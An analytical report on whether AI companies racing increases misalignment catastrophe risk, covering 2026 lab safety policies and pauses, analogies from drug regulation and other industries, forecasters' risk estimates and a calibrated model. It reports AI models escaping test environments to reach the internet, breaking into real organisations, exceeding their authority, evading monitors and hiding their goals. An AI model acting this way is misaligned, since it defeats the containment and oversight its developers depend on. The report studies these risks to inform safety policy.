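The table has no row for the case that the race models describe, a close rival that takes less care. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. The 2013 race model predicts that a leader will be more careful the further ahead it is, and the company policy in the first row fits that prediction.

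The promise in the second row has some merit because it gives rivals a reason to be careful. Their care would bind Anthropic too, much as a conditionally safe player responds to safety with safety. However, the promise requires strong evidence about every competitor with such a model, so one careless or secretive competitor would release Anthropic from it.

Critics doubt that the remaining promises mean much. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company is giving up on hard commitments and will rely on its own judgement that the benefits exceed the risks. He adds that it had already changed requirements when they were inconvenient. Anthropic did narrow one requirement in May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, by no longer requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It justified the change by the kind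 of threat it was guarding against and did not mention rivals.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Version 3.4, dated 8 July, still included the appendix on competitors.

### What the companies held back in 2026

The written promises became weaker, but within months the companies were pausing anyway. OpenAI did so most often:

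| What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Some work on its Astra model | Tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability | From 7 August; release began on 3 September |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | It wanted more evidence of alignment first | Until 28 August |
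| Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 20 September to 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authority | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

None of these pauses stopped all of OpenAI's work. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August pause (Fortune, 2026). The September pause was broader because it covered internal use as well as training, but OpenAI still released new versions of its Sol and Luna models in the last full week of that month (Gangwar, 2026).

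Anthropic also slowed down after its models broke into three real organisations during tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

Meta's case is less clear. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. The delay is weak evidence of restraint because only Meta has explained it, and companies can also delay models for commercial or technical reasons.

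### Incidents or foresight?

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. This is partly right, since OpenAI decided to slow work on Astra because of tests it ran before release. It told the public the day after concluding that "we cannot rule out" a Critical level of ability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

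That slowdown is the best example of a written commitment working. The framework required safeguards during development at the Critical level, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed down for that reason. The company had little to gain commercially from slowing down. Its account of that summer, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), does not mention the clause about rivals. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first at the Critical level.

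OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra also came before any public harm. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

The pauses in training are different, because they mostly followed escapes. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its strongest models from running code or using online tools in its research clusters, then restored this work piece by piece. Both the breach and the test results for Astra led to the two-week pause. The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet.

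OpenAI was also late in revising its rules. In its 2025 framework, it expected to revise them before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached that level, it was still rewriting them.

The September escape also suggests that the August pause was too short. OpenAI had used those two weeks to strengthen its research environments and test them with attacks, but a model got out of one about a month later. During the second pause, teams of AI agents tested the defences again. They found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it fixed these problems and found no easy route to the internet that agents could use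 while hiding from its monitors.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found other weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two outside groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

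### Did the pauses cost anything?

OpenAI does not seem to have lost much ground by pausing. It says GPT-6.2 Astra, released nearly two months after it dropped the previous version, beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost. This is OpenAI's own claim, and it covers only one test.

OpenAI's pauses may show that caution hurts a company less than the race models suggest, at least if it has other products to sell while it waits. But OpenAI's main rival had paused some of its own training that summer, so the pauses don't clearly show what happens when one company slows down alone. They were also too short to show whether OpenAI would have accepted second place.

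The two training pauses of known length total about 25 days, a small part of the six to seven months by which China is thought to be behind. By comparison, coordination adds 51 months to the takeoff period in Gan's model. The pauses added little time for alignment research, whatever else they achieved.

Permanent changes may matter more than the days lost. OpenAI now trains its strongest models without live internet access and monitors them far more widely. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored systems, and says the stricter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The estimate quantifies part of the safety tax, which OpenAI accepted without any rule binding its rivals. OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that its new safety reviews slow releases.

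These measures mainly make models easier to contain and monitor, so an escape is less likely to go unnoticed. They do less to ensure that a model has the goals its developers intended. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on models having those goals during training. How much the measures reduce the risk of catastrophe therefore depends on whether containment still works for much stronger systems.

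### Calls to slow down together

The companies' leaders have since said publicly that they would prefer to slow down together. In July 2026 a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for joint restraint. Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global co-operation. This is consistent with Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge in February, since Amodei was asking for the collective action that the company had said it could not replace on its own.

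Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's position. So the step companies were willing to take alone was the one that slows nobody down, but it could still help, because secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

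The voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which includes controls and audits, contains the same kind of commitment. Donald Trump, who signed it with the companies, had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press report *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Auditors could tell whether a company neglects its own safety rules, but not whether it is moving too fast, because the accord does not define what speed would be excessive.

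Seven weeks later, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It is the company's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response to the rating, and sold the model to subscribers immediately.

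## How much harm has haste done in other fields?

AI companies have shortened some tests and loosened some promises, but nobody has measured how many failures resulted. Researchers have measured the effect of haste in older industries, where failures are common enough to count. Their results are easiest to compare as the ratio of the failure rate in hurried or contested cases to the rate in the rest. A ratio of 1 means haste made no difference.

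### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug approval has the best data. In 1992 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The deadline was six months for urgently needed drugs and twelve months for others, and Congress cut the twelve months to ten in 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for its staff.

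Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its review deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. FDA officials found errors in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures while arguing that the agency's own records also contained mistakes, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures, which cover 1993 to 2005, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*.

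These percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from roughly 1.4 to 6.5. The effect could be modest or very large.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the exercise with more outcomes and more controls. It first checked that the deadlines changed the agency's behaviour, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Urgent drugs under the six-month deadline were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, a peak that did not exist before 1992. For other drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress changed the deadline, which is good evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

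They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Approval in the last two months before the deadline multiplied the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a label, by 3.27. It multiplied the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons by 6.92. Odds ratios exaggerate a ratio of rates slightly. If p is the failure rate among the other drugs and OR is the odds ratio, then

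ratio of rates = OR/(1 − p + p × OR)

If 5 percent of the other drugs received a new warning, the ratio for warnings is about 2.9. If 1 percent were withdrawn, the ratio for withdrawals is about 6.5. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is much less certain.

The main weakness of both studies is that the drugs approved near the deadline were not a random sample. Reviewers approve straightforward drugs early and may still be working on difficult ones when the deadline arrives. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. They also compared the drugs with ones approved at the same point in the review before deadlines existed, and the result held up.

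In 2017, Schick and colleagues, two of whom had also written the FDA's 2008 reply, again questioned how robust the finding was. But among novel treatments the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, those approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). In the same group, treatments reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. The danger therefore seems to come from ending reviews of difficult cases too early rather than from quick review itself, since easy cases need less time.

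### December approvals

Drug regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020) found that 18.6 percent of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving, but only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year, but only in Asia. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers like to finish pending work before a break.

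In both American and European data, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The American estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Adverse-effect reports are a rough measure, because a popular drug can collect more of them than a dangerous drug that few people take. In the American data, the effect remained after controls for sales and usage were added. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to exploit a lax month. The effect was also larger in years when December was busier, as one would expect if workload were the cause.

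Cohen and colleagues use this to estimate yearly deaths. About 77 drugs a year win approval in December in the United States and the European Union, and an ordinary drug collects about 1,200 reports. An extra 20 percent for those drugs is roughly 18,500 reports a year, of which about 7.6 percent, or 1,400, are deaths. Other assumptions give up to 9,000 deaths. But each report records only a suspicion that the drug was the cause, and the total leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues accept that hurried reviews could do good overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

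None of this evidence concerns competition. The drug studies measure the effects of time pressure, whatever its cause, and the FDA has no rival that might approve a drug first.

### Scientists racing to publish

Biologists who work out the shapes of proteins race to publish because the first to do so gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2020) model a scientist who decides how long to work on a project before publishing. Each extra month improves the work but raises the risk that someone else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts they will be the most rushed and the worst done.

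Protein research is a good place to test the effect of haste because quality is measurable. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records each structure's resolution and how well it fits the experimental data. As Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, scientists also report when they take a sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, so researchers can see how many teams are working on the same protein.

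In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found that, as predicted, protein structures with more potential drew more competition, and scientists finished them sooner and at lower quality. Important proteins may also be harder to work out, which could explain the lower quality. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first. The link between a protein's potential and poor quality was weaker for them, which suggests that racing lowers quality and that the difficulty of the proteins is not the only cause.

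The effect can't be expressed as a ratio of failure rates, because a less accurate structure is not a failed one. Hill and Stein instead estimate the cost of bringing the archive's poor structures up to standard at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A team can return to a protein and solve it again, which is an important difference from AI.

### Banks with less to lose

Competition can also encourage risk by reducing what a firm would lose if it failed. A bank's charter value is the worth of its right to stay in business, including its expected profits. Owners with a valuable charter are careful because failure would destroy it. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this to explain why serious problems in American banking began only in the early 1980s, when deposit insurance had existed for about fifty years. Every bank paid the same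 rate for insurance however much risk it took, so banks had always had an incentive to gamble. Keeley argued that growing competition reduced charter values, and banks then took riskier assets and held less capital.

Keeley tested whether banks with more market power had a lower risk of default, using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. The study inferred that risk from banks' capital and the interest they paid on uninsured deposits, so it gives neither a count of failures nor a ratio of failure rates. Its measure of market power, the market value of a bank's assets relative to their book value, could also reflect good management, which would itself make a bank safer.

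Later work reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), Boyd and De Nicolò pointed out that banks with few competitors charge more for loans, and that borrowers who pay more interest are more likely to default. With Jalal, they found in American and international data that banks were closer to failure in markets where a few banks dominated. Competition can therefore make a bank more willing to take risks while making its borrowers safer, and which effect is larger seems to vary by market.

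The first of these effects has a fairly direct counterpart in AI. A company with a large, secure income has more to lose from a disaster than one about to run out of money or drop out of the race. The second has no obvious counterpart, so the later banking research is weaker evidence that competition would make AI safer.

### Airlines after deregulation

In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes. New airlines entered and prices fell. The accident rate kept falling, although many people expected airlines to cut spending on maintenance and training. Better aircraft, navigation and training were reducing accidents anyway, so the decline doesn't show how competition affected safety.

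In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. Financial pressure seems to have made airlines somewhat less safe, but the evidence is a correlation, and bad management could cause both losses and accidents.

The two results are compatible because deregulation left the safety rules in place. The Federal Aviation Administration still certified aircraft and pilots, and every airline had to meet the same minimum standards while it competed on price. Airlines are therefore a counterexample to the claim that competition always makes an industry more dangerous, but they provide little evidence about industries without such standards.

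### Comparing the effects

| Comparison | What counts as failure | Ratio | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved near a deadline, 1993–2005 | Severe safety problem | 3.0 | About 24 failures in all |
| Drugs in the last two months before a deadline (Carpenter and colleagues) | New black-box warning | about 2.9 | Difficult drugs may take longest |
| The same drugs | Withdrawal for safety | about 6.5 | Very few withdrawals |
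| Drugs approved in December (Cohen and colleagues) | Reported adverse effect | about 1.2 | Reports depend on use |
| Contested protein structures (Hill and Stein) | Lower quality, not failure | none | Important proteins may be harder |
| Banks facing more competition (Keeley) | Risk of default, not failure | none | Later work finds the opposite |
| Airlines after and before deregulation | Accident | below 1 | Technology improved at the same time |

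All the ratios above 1 come from studies of drug regulators under time pressure, not of firms competing with one another. Studies of rivalry either measured something other than failures or found trends that had other causes. These fields provide no single estimate of how racing affects the rate of disasters.

If the drug ratios applied to AI, racing would multiply the cumulative hazard of misalignment catastrophe by the same amounts. If the probability of catastrophe under coordinated development were 10 percent, a ratio of 1.2 would raise it to 12 percent, a ratio of 1.9 to 18 percent, and a ratio of 3 to 27 percent. Racing would therefore add between 2 and 17 percentage points. If the starting probability were 1 percent, even a ratio of 3 would add only 2 points.

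### What carries over to AI

The reason drug reviewers hurry probably applies to AI companies too. Carpenter and colleagues note that a missed deadline is easy to see and brings a quick penalty, whereas the consequences of a bad decision are uncertain and appear slowly, if at all. A late model release is just as visible, and a model's hidden goals may be even harder to detect than a drug's side effects. The logic of Hill and Stein's model should also apply. If the most valuable projects attract the most rivals, companies would feel the most pressure to hurry with the systems closest to outperforming humans, which are also the most dangerous.

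The size of the effect is much harder to transfer to AI. A drug reviewer who gets another month spends it studying evidence from finished clinical trials. An alignment researcher who gets another month may be working on a question that nobody yet knows how to answer, so the time could achieve less. Delaying AI also adds state hazard, the risk that builds up during the wait, whereas a drug waiting for approval does no harm to the public. Both differences suggest a smaller ratio for AI.

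Other differences suggest that haste would do more harm in AI than in drug review. The drug studies compare reviews that differ by a few months and come after human trials that typically last five to ten years. In Gan's model, racing shortens the whole takeoff period by years, which would affect every stage of the work. Even when drug reviews are rushed, an outside agency must still approve a drug before its maker can sell it. AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough, and their internal reviewers share the company's interest in being first.

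The older industries also learn from their failures. Among the novel drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, after which the FDA could change the label or take the drug off the market. Air-crash investigators publish their findings, so other airlines can correct the same fault. The failure rate can therefore fall even while competition increases. AI developers can learn from small incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, but not from an irreversible loss of control.

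Most of the losses in these fields stayed with one product or firm. A dangerous drug harms the people who take it, and a crash damages one airline's reputation and may send its passengers to a competitor. That gives each firm a private reason to be careful, which probably helps explain why airlines stayed safe under competition. A misalignment catastrophe would spare nobody, so a cautious AI developer would gain no such advantage over a careless one. Banking is the closest parallel, because deposit insurance let a failing bank pass part of its losses to others, and researchers still disagree about how competition affects risk there.

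## What risk do forecasters give for racing and for coordinated development?

There is no record of misalignment catastrophes to count, so estimates of how much racing adds to the risk have to come from forecasters' judgement. A forecast helps only if the same person or group gives one probability for racing and another for a slower or coordinated path. If the two probabilities come from different people, the difference between them also reflects their disagreements about AI.

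### The AI Futures Project's worked example

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting team, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In the team's worked example of August 2026, imaginary risk assessors put the chance of irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent in an 18-month race and about 40 percent with a cap on each company's risk. The team had spent less than a week on its proposals.

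The AI Futures Project gives reasons for the drop but no calculation. A company with a risk limit would have to withdraw a model caught trying to align its successor to itself, and would need a plan for a training run that ends with a stronger model than expected. The risk stays as high as 40 percent partly because American rules don't bind China. The forecasters think domestic limits can provide at most a year or so of extra time, whereas an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

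They also turn the 40 percent into a monthly limit of roughly 1 percent for each of three companies. This limit gives a total risk of 40 percent if the takeoff period still lasts about 17 months, since 3 × 0.01 × 17 is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which converts to a probability of 40 percent. But the limit is meant to make the period longer. If it added a year, the period would last 30 months, and three companies at 1 percent a month would reach 59 percent. To stay at 40 percent, each company would have to keep below about 0.6 percent a month. The example supports a gap of 35 points if the total risk is 40 percent, or 16 points if it is 59 percent.

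The event is also hard to define. The forecasters could date a takeover from when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or from when a billion people have died. They lean towards the earlier kind of threshold because governments could no longer intervene by the time of the later kind. The earlier kind gives a higher probability, since some futures would reach it without ever reaching the death toll.

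### Plan A and its alternatives

AI Futures Project's most detailed account of coordination is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario built around a deal called Plan A. The team presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The forecasters estimate that this would cover 98.5 percent of existing chips. Both countries then raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centres and use them to work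 on alignment. Companies publish their AI research, which spreads safety findings and lets outsiders spot careless work.

The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the alternatives that the scenario considers:

| Plan | What happens | Who slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China make a verified deal | Both, and later other countries |
| B | The United States sabotages rival projects to gain time | Rivals, by force |
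| C | The leader spends its lead on caution | The leader, while its lead lasts |
| D | Everyone races to superintelligence | Nobody |
| S | Governments shut down frontier development | Everyone |

Plans A and S are coordinated development, and Plan D is racing. The worked example's 40 percent fits Plan C best, because the example relies on the American lead over China.

In a podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if Plan A happens. He compared going ahead to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he considers every alternative worse. The scenario's authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

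He argues for a long delay because a capable AI system that understood its situation could hide its bad goals until hiding them no longer mattered. Developers therefore could not rely on noticing a fault and repairing it, the way OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. He also expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes to restart a training run with a different design, which would take more than a few months in total. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if humans did all the research, but finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people.

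### Comparing 75 percent with 15 percent

The 60-point gap between Kokotajlo's 15 percent and his team's 75 percent is an unreliable estimate of how much racing adds to the risk, because the two numbers measure different things. Some of those differences make the estimate too high and others make it too low.

Total catastrophe could include a war or a dictatorship as well as AI takeover. If a third of the 15 percent came from those other causes, the risk of misalignment catastrophe under Plan A would be 10 percent and the gap would be 65 points. The 75 percent covers only the takeoff period, while Plan A continues to superintelligence in 2040. Including the risk from racing after takeoff would also widen the gap.

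The 75 percent figure was an illustration, though, and Kokotajlo was less precise about racing when he told the podcast that it was "more likely than not under current conditions" that AI systems would turn on people. If he meant 55 percent, the gap would be 40 points.

A forecast "given Plan A" covers only the futures in which Washington and Beijing reach such a deal. Governments capable of that would probably also handle a race better, so part of the difference between 15 and 75 percent may reflect better governments rather than the deal. Or they might agree only after frightening accidents, in futures where alignment had proved unusually hard, and then the deal would reduce risk by more than the difference suggests.

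### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, gives a wider range in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under the plan that needs the most political will and 75 percent under Plan E, in which almost nobody works on the problem. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works to reduce the risk with limited computing power.

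The 68-point gap between his estimates for Plan A and Plan E reflects more than speed, because political support, safety staff and computing power for safety also fall from Plan A to Plan E. Today's race looks more like his Plan D than his Plan E, since the leading companies have safety teams, however underfunded. His estimate of the risk that racing adds today would then be smaller than 68 points.

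| Who and when | Event | Period | Racing | Slower path | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | Takeoff period | 75% | about 40%, American companies only | 35 points | 1.9 |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | AI turning on people; total catastrophe under Plan A | No end date | over 50% | about 15% | over 35 points | over 3.3 |
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | AI takeover | No end date | 75% (Plan E) | 7% (Plan A) | 68 points | 10.7 |

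Forecasters disagree more about the effect of racing than the differences between their paired estimates suggest. The AI Futures Project's racing case has 2.7 times the cumulative hazard of its slower one. The factor is at least 4.3 for Kokotajlo and about 19 for Greenblatt. The AI Futures Project's ratio is close to the effect of deadlines on drug safety, where hurried approvals had roughly two to three times as many later problems. Greenblatt's is far above anything measured in that field, although a decade of extra work under an international agreement is also a much bigger change than a few more weeks of drug review.

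### Critics of Plan A

The critics quoted by thezvi argue mostly about premises and don't give separate probabilities for racing and coordinated development. Their reasons still imply something about how much risk racing adds.

Some think the risk is low on either path. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds Plan A implausible from the start because he doubts that superintelligence would be anything like all-powerful. Ramez Naam argues that AI shows steep diminishing returns, which make a runaway acceleration driven by software alone improbable. He says he would change his mind given evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and antisocial motives in AI systems. He supports outside audits but thinks Plan A's controls on computing would probably lead to authoritarianism. If Lee and Naam are right, the racing penalty is close to zero because there is little risk for coordination to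 remove, and the controls would do serious harm that the penalty doesn't include.

Maxwell Tabarrok questions the value of delay, asking what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Anthropic's Mythos safe. He notes that alignment has improved alongside capability, and he expects companies to keep investing in it without being told to because customers want AI systems that behave. If he is right, racing could add little risk even if AI is dangerous. Thomas Larsen, who defends Plan A, replied that the plan recommends moving quickly to expert-level systems and pausing only then, when there would be something relevant to study.

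Tabarrok's argument is strongest for faults that customers can see, such as ignoring instructions, because those faults reduce sales. A model that hides its goals could still sell very well. Whether he or Kokotajlo is closer to the truth therefore depends largely on how many dangerous faults show up in ordinary use.

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. If people learn to manage AI mainly by using it and correcting mistakes, a restrictive agreement could slow that learning as well as the danger. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the forecasters dispute his description of their plan and say the exact opposite is true.

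Tom Davidson accepts more of the premises but worries that unused computing power would build up during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed, developers would race with far more chips than they had when it began. The scenario also describes such a race as "much faster and more dangerous" than one without any deal, in a passage quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. Its remedy is for the governments to destroy the data centres built since the deal began if the deal breaks down.

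People who consider racing only moderately dangerous have much more reason to share Davidson's concern. If racing carries a 75 percent risk, a lasting deal 5 percent and a collapsed deal 90 percent, making the deal reduces the risk unless its chance of collapse exceeds 82 percent. If the figures are instead 10, 2 and 30 percent, that threshold falls to 29 percent.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects Plan A to fail because he thinks humans and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He favours a shutdown (Plan S). In his view, the risk would be high under both racing and Plan A, so choosing Plan A over racing would reduce it only a little, while Plan S could reduce it a lot. He still sees some value in Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to stop.

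Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin says he doesn't know whether AI will remain a normal technology or become superintelligent around 2030. Someone in his position might consider the two equally likely, and put the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent under racing and 15 percent under coordination if AI becomes superintelligent, and at 1 percent either way if it remains a normal technology. Averaging the two cases gives a risk of 38 percent under racing and 8 percent under coordination. Racing then adds 30 percentage points, compared with 60 for someone certain of superintelligence. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that much of the disagreement about racing is about how powerful AI will become.

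### Estimates that don't separate the paths

Most published estimates of AI risk are unconditional, meaning that they give one probability across all scenarios. LongtermWiki's *Misaligned Catastrophe*, a secondary compilation, reports a median expert estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent for extinction risk by 2100. The mean is higher because a minority of experts give very high estimates.

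An unconditional estimate combines the two paths. If c is the chance of coordination, then

overall risk = c × (risk under coordination) + (1 − c) × (risk under racing)

Suppose three people all put the overall risk at 5 percent and the chance of coordination at 10 percent. The first thinks the risk is 5 percent under both racing and coordination, so the penalty is zero. The second thinks it is about 5.4 percent under racing and 1 percent under coordination, a penalty of 4.4 points. The third thinks it is 4 percent under racing and 14 percent under coordination, a penalty of minus 10 points. A survey that asked only for the overall risk would get the same answer from all three.

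The estimate does set an upper limit on the racing penalty. Even if coordination removed all the risk, the risk under racing could be at most 5/0.9, or about 5.6 percent, so none of these people can consistently believe in a penalty above 5.6 points. At the mean of 14.4 percent, the limit is 16 points. Both limits are far below the differences in the table of pairs. The comparison is imperfect because extinction excludes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Still, the typical respondent's view of the danger is hard to reconcile with a racing penalty of 35 points or more.

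Personal estimates, often called p(doom), are even harder to combine. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* collects many of them and warns that they differ in what counts as doom, over what period, and under what conditions. One person might estimate 10 percent assuming that governments will intervene, while another might assume that they won't. The difference between their estimates would not show how much risk racing adds, even if both were good forecasts.

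### How far to trust these judgements

The three pairs of estimates do not come from independent sources. Kokotajlo heads the team behind the worked example, and thezvi names Greenblatt among the people behind Plan A. The forecasters also divide up the problem in a similar way. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes how the team has long used the labels Plan A to Plan D internally. The forecasters broadly agree that AI could soon speed up its own development, that misalignment is likely without a large effort to prevent it, and that extra time would help a great deal. Anyone who starts from those assumptions will conclude that racing adds a lot of risk, so their agreement adds little evidence that the assumptions are true.

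Greenblatt and Kokotajlo have better forecasting records than most people who write about AI. According to thezvi, Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, and a scenario Kokotajlo wrote years earlier closely resembles 2026. These successes are good evidence that they can forecast how fast AI will improve, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast how a treaty would affect the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, since nobody has been able to score such forecasts or learn from their errors.

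Advocacy may also affect the estimates. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, and a large gap in risk between racing and coordination supports that recommendation. But its members concede that Plan A could also end in catastrophe, which they would have little reason to say if they only wanted to persuade. Critics can have a stake too, as Krier works for a company that Plan A would restrict.

Future evidence could narrow the disagreement. Buterin proposes that both sides agree in advance on events that would show AI becoming seriously dangerous, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them happen. thezvi doubts that anyone would honour such a bargain, because people have already rushed past several developments that they once called red lines. Forecasters could act without a political bargain by publishing what they would expect to see under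 each view and how seeing it would change their estimates for racing and for coordinated development.

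## How much risk does racing add in a calibrated model?

Gan's model lets readers change one assumption and see how the racing penalty changes, which the forecasters' estimates do not allow. Gan calibrated the model by adjusting its unknown quantities until it reproduced a few chosen targets. The main targets come from the AI Futures Project's worked example: three companies, an 18-month takeoff period, and a risk of 75 percent at full speed or about 40 percent with a cap. The calibrated model then gives the risk at speeds the forecasters did not consider.

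### From computing power to catastrophe

Each company's computing power doubles every six months, whatever the company does. The company divides this power among serving paying customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent.

Capability is an index that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. It grows at this rate:

speed of progress = research productivity × √(research share × computing power)

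Stronger models speed up research, so research productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff period. At full speed, capability therefore takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only 3 more to cover the rest.

Because of the square root, a company that halves its research share loses less than half its speed. The slower company also has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the takeoff by only about four months, from 18 to 22. A rule meant to add years of delay has to cut research very deeply.

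Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and the hazard at any moment is

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−S)

At the usual 5 percent share, a month of safety research adds 0.086 to S. A year adds 1.03, which cuts every later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan assumes half of this learning would happen without dedicated computing power, for instance because companies study models they have already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so a company that quadrupled its safety share would learn 1.5 times as fast.

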